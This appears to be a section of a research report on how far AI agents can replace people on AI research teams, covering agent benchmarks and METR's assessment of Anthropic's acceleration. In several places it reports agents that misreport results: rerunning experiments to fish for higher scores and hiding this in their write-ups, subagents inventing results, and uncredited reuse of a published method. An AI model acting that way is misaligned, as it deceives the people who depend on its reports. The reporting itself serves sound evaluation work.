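### One engineer in place of four

The most dramatic result comes from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto et al., 2026) describes how one engineer built a digital signature service there in August and September 2025 by directing four AI agents. One agent worked out requirements, one wrote detailed specifications, and two wrote code. The bank had planned for four people to do the job in six three-week sprints (fixed periods of work), and the engineer finished it in three. All 113 integration tests passed, and reviewers found one defect before release.

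The plan called for four people to work for 18 weeks, or 72 person-weeks. One engineer finished in nine weeks, which is eight times the productivity the plan assumed. But the plan seems to have allowed more time than the team needed, since the bank's team had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints and this project had five. Measured against that record, the gain is between five- and sevenfold.

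The study's measure of effort is too inconsistent to settle the matter. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that hours per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 to 2.2 and call this a 51% reduction, but those figures give 75%. The project contained 890 units of complexity, so at 2.2 hours each it would have taken 1,958 hours, more than there are in nine weeks. Elsewhere they give 0.46 hours per unit, which fits one engineer's working time but implies a nineteenfold gain in productivity. An AI system assigned the complexity scores and tended to rate some kinds of work higher than others, so none of these ratios is very reliable. The finding that one engineer built a working product in nine weeks is more reliable.

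Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the engineer's time saving to fewer handovers, and less of it to faster coding. A question that once needed a meeting between product, security and testing staff took minutes instead of days, because one person and a set of agents covered all of those roles. Work was still delayed where the bank required outside approval, and each piece took 15 to 20 days from start to finish even as output rose. The "one-person squad" also relied on people who weren't counted as members, including an accessibility specialist and the staff who approved each release.

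The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's own systems, and so could tell when an agent was wrong. Few people have that combination of breadth and local knowledge. If the engineer had fallen ill, nobody else would have understood the project. Vilas Boas and colleagues would prefer two engineers and a part-time product strategist, though they haven't tested that arrangement. They also think extra people remain valuable when a project's goals are uncertain, its subject is unfamiliar, or mistakes could do wide damage, all of which are true of building a new frontier model.

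### What carries over to model building

None of these studies measured a frontier training project, and few deliberately varied the number of people. The Procter & Gamble experiment compared one person with two. The bank compared one person with four, but on a single project with no control group. Most tasks took between 40 minutes and a day, so the researchers saw little of the problems of large teams, such as staff turnover or a decision in one group that breaks another group's work months later.

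The results probably apply best to the parts of model building that resemble ordinary software work: cleaning data, writing experiment code, and building evaluation programs. For these tasks, the older numbers likely understate what agents can do now, because most participants used models from 2025 or earlier. A small team repeating a well-documented recipe also resembles the engineer at the bank, who worked from precise specifications in a familiar field.

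These studies apply less well to research that depends on scarce chips, because their participants could try an idea as soon as they had it. When experiments have to wait for a cluster, the value of writing them faster depends on how well researchers choose which ones to run.

The Procter & Gamble study has some evidence on how well people choose between ideas when they use AI. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time, whether alone or in pairs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been too agreeable, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't fully worked them out themselves. AI users still did better overall, because their ideas were better to begin with. But a wrong choice in a large training run wastes far more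 than the afternoon it wasted in the study, which gives a laboratory a reason to keep a second or third person who will argue.

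## Tests of AI agents doing research without people

An AI agent can replace a member of a research team only if it can do that person's job. Some people write code and keep experiments running, and others tune methods to work better. Someone also has to choose the question, notice when an approach has failed, and check results before anyone relies on them. Researchers have tested which of these jobs agents can do by giving them whole tasks and leaving them to work alone for hours or days. The agents do nearly all of the engineering and much of the tuning, but they are still bad at choosing questions and checking results.

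### What an agent's budget buys

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare an agent with a person who has the same budget. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the two would make equal progress on a problem. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants have to reach a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips, but they can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that these improvements took about 1,650 hours of work, or roughly one person's working year, not counting the earlier research that contestants borrowed from.

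METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two of the most successful contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code, and adjusted those estimates upwards because they were lower than the contestants' own. METR's final figure was about 16 hours per 1%, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour and was rounded to $2,500. Recent human progress has been steady enough to plot as a straight line, with 2% costing $5,000 and 4% costing $10,000.

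METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend over five days on running the model and on chips for its experiments. The models started from a record set in March 2026. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. To check for this, METR reran the best variants many times. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the reruns, which gives them a horizon of $0. The real speedup in training was about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5.

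The better agents made most of their progress early, so their curves start above the human line and later cross it. Opus 4.8's curve crosses at about $3,300, where the agent and a person would each have gained about 1.3%, and GPT-5.5's crosses at $2,300. With the full $10,000, a person would gain more than twice as much as Opus 4.8 did. An employer should switch to people before the horizon, as soon as the next dollar would buy more progress from a person. Agents therefore save less money than the horizon suggests.

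These figures depend heavily on METR's rough estimate of what human work costs. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if the same improvement costs $10,000.

In METR's tests, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two contestants, who together set 25 records, had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR thinks its setup was wasteful because the agents always had 32 chips available. Even so, a team short of chips may lose more than it saves by replacing a thoughtful engineer with an agent.

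A person also had to decide which changes to keep. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas but only 50% to 60% of the speed-up, and described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agents had fitted them to the exact loss at which timing stops. GPT-5.5 found a better way to feed data to the chips, which the maintainer considered the agents' best idea.

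### Longer runs and newer models

The AI company Prime Intellect later ran a larger, related test. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The starting method takes 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. After 811 experiments, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap.

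| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The table gives each model's best result from an average of eight or nine runs per model, so a typical run did worse. No model matched the human record. Fable 5 made half its progress on the first day, so its returns were diminishing too, but it was still finding improvements long after most other runs had ended.

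The 82% of a gap that Prime Intellect's agents closed isn't directly comparable to METR's 1.5%, because Prime Intellect's agents had more room to improve. They started from a method that people had already shown how to shorten by 21%, whereas METR's started close to the best that anyone had achieved. Agents may also remember published records. In some earlier METR runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 named later human improvements and then applied them.

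Comparing models within the same test is safer. In about three days, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap and Opus 5 closed 54%. That is a large gain from one version to the next, but one good run from each model is weak evidence.

### Matching skilled people on checkable tasks

The best models have caught up with many skilled people on tasks with clear answers. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. They also updated METR's estimates of the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In the update, public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

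This is compatible with the modest NanoGPT results. METR's testers were skilled people doing a set task, while the NanoGPT records are the best results that dozens of enthusiasts achieved in two years. An agent can replace a competent engineer on a well-defined task and still add little to a method that experts have already refined.

An agent that succeeds half the time may still be reliable enough to replace someone if a program can check its answers, because the agent can try several times and the program can pick out a correct answer. Four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, produce at least one correct answer 94% of the time. In practice the figure is lower, because attempts will often fail for the same reason. If no program can check the answers, a person has to read all four.

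### Two research questions and two rejections

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no program could grade. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

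The agents completed all the engineering the research required. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and when an idea failed, they treated the failure as a finding. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as poor judgement about what publishable research requires.

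They identify four other failures, which made the first one harder to correct:

- The agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.
- They didn't go back and start again. One discarded six approaches in 14 hours and then stuck with a negative result for the rest of the run.
- They managed their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
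- They stopped following instructions as the run went on. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized. But the reviews mixed fatal flaws with many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An experienced researcher might have redirected the agents in a few minutes by explaining that the dataset was too small to rule anything out. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test how much such advice would have helped. Their result is therefore strong evidence that agents can't do this research without people, but much weaker evidence that they need more than one or two people checking in every day. METR tried to measure people and agents working together in its study inside Anthropic.

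Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether the model or its software caused the failures, they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent used better data but otherwise failed in much the same way.

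### Rediscovering a known improvement

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a second test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a post-training method as good as one that people have recently published. The agent has a numerical target but chooses how to reach it. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the test without having seen the SDPO paper and without internet access. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $6,000 at $2 an hour.

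Fable 5's method produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%, and that gain seemed to come from copying existing techniques. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score.

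Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their records show that they recognized this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own.

Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught subagents that misreported results. The InnovationEval agents may have cheated because they had a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a paper to write, but the tests also used different models and software. A small team can't always tell a misleading report from an honest one until somebody checks the experiments. Owen and Bye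 conclude that people would have to check all of an agent's research, which cancels some of the time it saves.

The newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their skill was easier to test than their originality. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one, at least when success required many experiments and careful interpretation. A tiny team may therefore be unable to reproduce some published methods just by giving the paper to an agent.

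Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a smaller result that supports the same conclusion. All five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges with a 12-hour limit, in which they had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Most research staff spend only part of their time inventing things. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its employees' regular work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

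In the October 2026 round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this score doesn't mean two-thirds of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The calculation was probably correct, but the conclusion would have badly misled a colleague who accepted it.

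The best score was much higher in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports an average of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a team can't simply use a second model as the judge.

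Work that scores 82% can still save a lot of labour, because correcting a decent draft is often faster than starting from nothing. How much it saves depends on where the mistakes are. A designer can notice and fix a cluttered chart in minutes, but a flawed experiment may take longer to diagnose than to run again.

### Why some research is easier to automate

Agents do best on tasks with checkable answers, partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, which a program can assign by running code to see whether it works or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

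A reliable test also helps the agent while it works. On NanoGPT, an agent can make progress even if most of its ideas are poor, because it can try 800 changes and keep those that reduce the number of training steps. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide whether a failed experiment was evidence against the idea or against the experiment, which it could not determine from a score.

The two types of work overlap more than these examples suggest. Agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had a clear score to improve, but they still pursued random variation in it instead of finding a better method. A score is most useful when small improvements add up and each can be confirmed quickly. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, but a new pretraining recipe may look good on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out may cost a developer millions of dollars.

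Newer models do better on open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kirgis and colleagues got better papers from Opus 4.8 when they let it reason for longer, but having Fable 5 rewrite the agent's instructions and tools to fix the failures helped little. Epoch AI has removed one chart-making task from its test of staff work because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

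Better AI reviewers could speed this up. If a model could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning, and open-ended research would become more like a checkable task. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations provide some, though weak, evidence that this is possible. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and both papers deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

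How much this matters for team size depends on how much frontier progress requires open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to bring fast gains in narrow areas such as efficiency, but not broad, explosive progress, because the parts agents can't do will hold back the rest. Kirgis and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development could proceed by improving well-defined scores. If most of it could, a few people with good judgement and plenty of chips could make a lot of progress.

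### Agents working together

A second agent takes seconds to start and needs no salary, so a small team might try to make up for missing colleagues by running many agents. None of these tests compared one agent with ten on the same budget, so they don't show how fast the returns from adding agents fall, but they do give some idea of the costs.

Running an agent twice does not give a developer twice the progress, even if the agent outperforms a person for the first $3,000 spent. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain types of improvement, so a second run duplicates the work of the first. It compares them to apple pickers of the same height, who can reach only the same fruit. A human colleague with different experience can find improvements that the agent misses.

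Agents also have to check each other. In the shadow evaluations, a main agent gave jobs to subagents, and in five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five because Kirgis and colleagues had told it to double-check. That is encouraging, but each check uses some of the budget the extra agents were meant to stretch.

Agents can also lose information at handovers. The bug in their software forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and after each restart the agent had to continue from its project files and a short summary. The restarts probably didn't decide the outcome, since the two runs produced about equally bad papers despite the difference in number. But the agents also lost track of instructions when the software condensed their working record to make room for more, which would happen on any long project.

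The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol used a setting that coordinates several agents. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and only the last few hundred dollars were available for writing the paper. Coordinating the agents may have added to the cost, but the original runs also used subagents and spent less than half as much. The difference could equally come from the model or its software.

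Agents work better in parallel when they share a reliable score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project in which parallel agents improved a method for training a stronger model with a weaker one, and did better than humans in a limited comparison. Agents in such a project have little to negotiate, because they can use the score to choose which result to keep.

Without a score like that, people have to combine the results. Suppose ten agents each finish one experiment a day, and a researcher needs two hours to check whether each result is real. The checking would take 20 hours a day, more than two full-time people can manage, and someone would still have to decide what the agents should try next.

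## What the records of the large laboratories show

The leading companies have hired quickly, even though they had capable coding agents before anyone else. If AI help made large staffs unnecessary, they should have been the first to cut theirs. Their internal records also give some idea of how much faster research goes when experts work with agents and have plenty of chips.

### Staff and spending

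Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from the news site The Information. OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 over about the same period. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. That is a round number from a news digest, but even 3,000 would be a tenfold increase in two and a half years, while AI was taking over most of the company's coding.

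Spending on compute has grown even faster. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic's compute spending works out to about $1.4 million per employee in 2023 and $8 million in 2026, although some of the compute serves customers. If the average employee cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, payroll would still be about an eighth of the 2026 compute bill.

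Lack of money doesn't limit hiring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute.

Anthropic has few employees for its revenue. Mentat points out that Google had about 32,000 when its revenue passed $30 billion a year, more than six times as many as Anthropic had at similar revenue. AI may account for part of the difference, but Anthropic also rents much of its computing from cloud companies, so other companies employ the people who build and run those data centres.

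The people who train models are a minority of the staff, so a company could also shrink its core modelling team while its total headcount grew. Anthropic gave METR internal data on headcount, but it hasn't published a breakdown that would show whether this has happened.

### Why author lists are a poor guide

Author lists on technical papers may be only a rough guide to the size of the core team, but they have grown longer. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success led many researchers to take up neural networks, had three authors. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, had eight, and the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 had 31. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credits about 280 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000.

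Teams did grow over those years, but probably not a thousandfold. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that another group had built with thousands of paid online workers. None of these people are among the AlexNet paper's three authors. The GPT-4 report, by contrast, names people who worked on legal matters, finance and communications. The Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 people for its V3 model in December 2024, including data annotators and business staff. Google's list for Gemini 2.5 is about fifteen times as long. Different rules about who counts as a contributor probably explain much of that gap.

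A list of names doesn't record how long each person worked. A hundred specialists who each spend 5% of a year on a project add a hundred names but only five years of labour. Anthropic publishes its reports on Claude under the company's name instead of listing individuals, so nobody can use them to check whether its teams have shrunk since agents began writing most of the code.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

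Output per person is easier to follow. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple had been 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Researchers also plan, read, discuss and interpret results, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. In July 2026 Kwa estimated how much it does mean, starting from a standard economic formula:

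research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β (beta) is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes it was half, roughly the median of what people said when asked, and that agents help with nothing except code. Eight times the code then raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula fixes how easily code can replace other work. Kwa varied that assumption and found that the answer hardly moved:

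| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimate is stable because researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, they spend less time coding and have a lot left for thinking. Total code could then have risen eightfold only if agents made each remaining hour of coding enormously productive. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller gain per hour produces the same eightfold rise.

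The initial share of time spent coding affects the uplift far more. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share is 30% instead of 50%, and 4.3 if it is 70%.

Kwa's figure is for "serial" uplift, which means that AI helps as much as making every researcher work 2.8 times as fast at everything. That is worth more than having 2.8 times as many researchers, because speeding people up doesn't add coordination work. About 35 researchers with this uplift could do what 100 did before, and even fewer might be enough because a smaller team spends less time coordinating. But they would need the same chips as the original 100.

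### Why lines of code may mislead

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise is really about 4.4-fold. With this adjustment, and assuming that agents speed up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. Wordiness probably can't explain most of the eightfold rise, though, because AI already wrote most of the code when the rise was 2.5-fold, and Kwa doubts that later models are much wordier.

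Kwa also notes that some of the extra code may add little value, like a dashboard nobody needs. A commenter on Kwa's note described a similar pattern in product work, where their team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Some of the extra coding may just be more fun than it used to be.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, gives these problems more weight. Rush roughly estimates that the true increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times, which would put the uplift at about 1.6. Rush also questions who counts as a contributor. Anthropic divides by the number of people who merged code in the previous twelve months, so the average can change when different people start or stop coding. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2 and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

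In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported more than that, with the median respondent saying AI had quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the figure were taken literally, AI would be as valuable to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post for the AI safety group, considered that very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

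### What METR found inside Anthropic

More code is only useful to a developer if it leads to better models. METR's assessment, published in November 2026, therefore looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people, spent just over eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

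METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the analysis included models Anthropic never released, which METR dated by the day most employees could use them. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the previous nineteen months.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress before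 late 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

Most of the METR team settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks, based on benchmarks and other evidence. Anthropic's own figures were similar. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

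METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, then by that guess AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2.

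In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had become unnecessary. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Staff disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI.

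METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. The reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing, so the 80% figure is much harder for outsiders to assess than the benchmark trend.

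Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. This commercial reason is plausible, since a competitor could use a list of what worked. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said many of its conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

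That judgement is more credible because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and said openly that it might lose access in future if it criticized redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits, but notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

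### How large an uplift a doubling requires

If AI roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the better methods researchers find for getting more out of the same chips. If each used to contribute half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

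Researchers also need chips to find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses a tenfold uplift, roughly, for late 2026.

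This is far above Kwa's 2.8. In Cotra's model, an uplift of 2.8 would make methods improve only 1.7 times as fast and raise the overall pace to between 1.3 and 1.5 times its old level. The figures differ partly because Kwa counted only help with coding, from the models Anthropic had in the spring. Much of the rest of the difference comes from the squaring, which magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If AI made methods improve 1.5 times as fast, the labour uplift would be a little over two; at three times as fast, it would be nine.

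Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift matches the Slack polls surprisingly well. The match is weak evidence for that figure, because developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. But many observers had expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra also doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring more people, however many, given the difficulty of coordinating them. If Cotra is right, a small team with Anthropic's internal tools and enough chips could do some work faster than a conventional team of any size. Other small teams can't rent those tools, and few can afford the chips.

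### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the second kind accounts for so much of the speed-up that AI's own share falls below half. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

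software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip becomes more useful. If the price of compute stays constant, a company should add chips until compute has grown by the same factor as labour. If AI doubles effective labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress would be 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress is twice as fast.

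Labour accounts for 55% of that combined gain and compute for 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute and leaving 20% unexplained. One of METR's interviewees described the company as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

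The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant price. A laboratory that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers. If chips get more expensive as it adds them, it will add fewer, and more of the combined gain will be due to AI. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic might also have been slow to shift its compute, but Tadepalli thinks that unlikely because frontier laboratories are constantly concerned with who gets the chips.

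One can also answer Tadepalli without disputing any of the arithmetic. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made them more useful, it wouldn't have added them without AI, and both gains would disappear. By that standard, METR could be right to attribute 80% to AI. Tadepalli's 44% is closer to what AI would have achieved if R&D compute had stayed on its old path.

For a small team, the second number is usually the relevant one. In the example, five researchers with a fixed allocation of chips get a speed-up of 1.46 from the same agents that give a company with $131 billion a speed-up of 2, because the company can buy more chips as agents improve.

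Anthropic's total spending can't show whether its R&D compute grew faster after October 2025, because the total includes the cost of serving customers. Total spending was also growing very quickly before progress sped up, and only growth above that earlier trend could explain the change.

### Why a more productive laboratory may hire more people

A company that gets more from each researcher can employ fewer of them or do more research. Greenblatt's formula helps show which is more profitable. Suppose first that AI multiplies each researcher's output, so that labour in the formula is the number of researchers times this multiplier. If the multiplier doubles and the chips stay the same, progress rises by 46%, and so does the amount that one more researcher would add. Unless salaries rise as much, the company should hire more researchers.

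Now suppose agents work as extra researchers who need no direction. If they do as much work as the existing staff, total labour doubles and progress again rises by 46%. But labour per chip also doubles, so one more human researcher would add 27% less than before. The company should hire fewer people, and might want to lay some off.

An outsider who saw only the speed of progress couldn't tell these two situations apart. METR's finding that AI still can't do the most important parts of training alone suggests that Anthropic is mostly in the first, as does the researcher's statement that hiring was the main cause of the speed-up. If agents become able to choose and interpret experiments without supervision, Anthropic could move into the second, and its past hiring would then be a poor guide to what it did next.

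Competition also encourages hiring, because a company that uses AI to cut its staff falls behind one that uses it to do more. The leading companies therefore have little reason to try building last year's model with fewer people, so their growth in headcount is weak evidence that it couldn't be done.

### Ways to track automation

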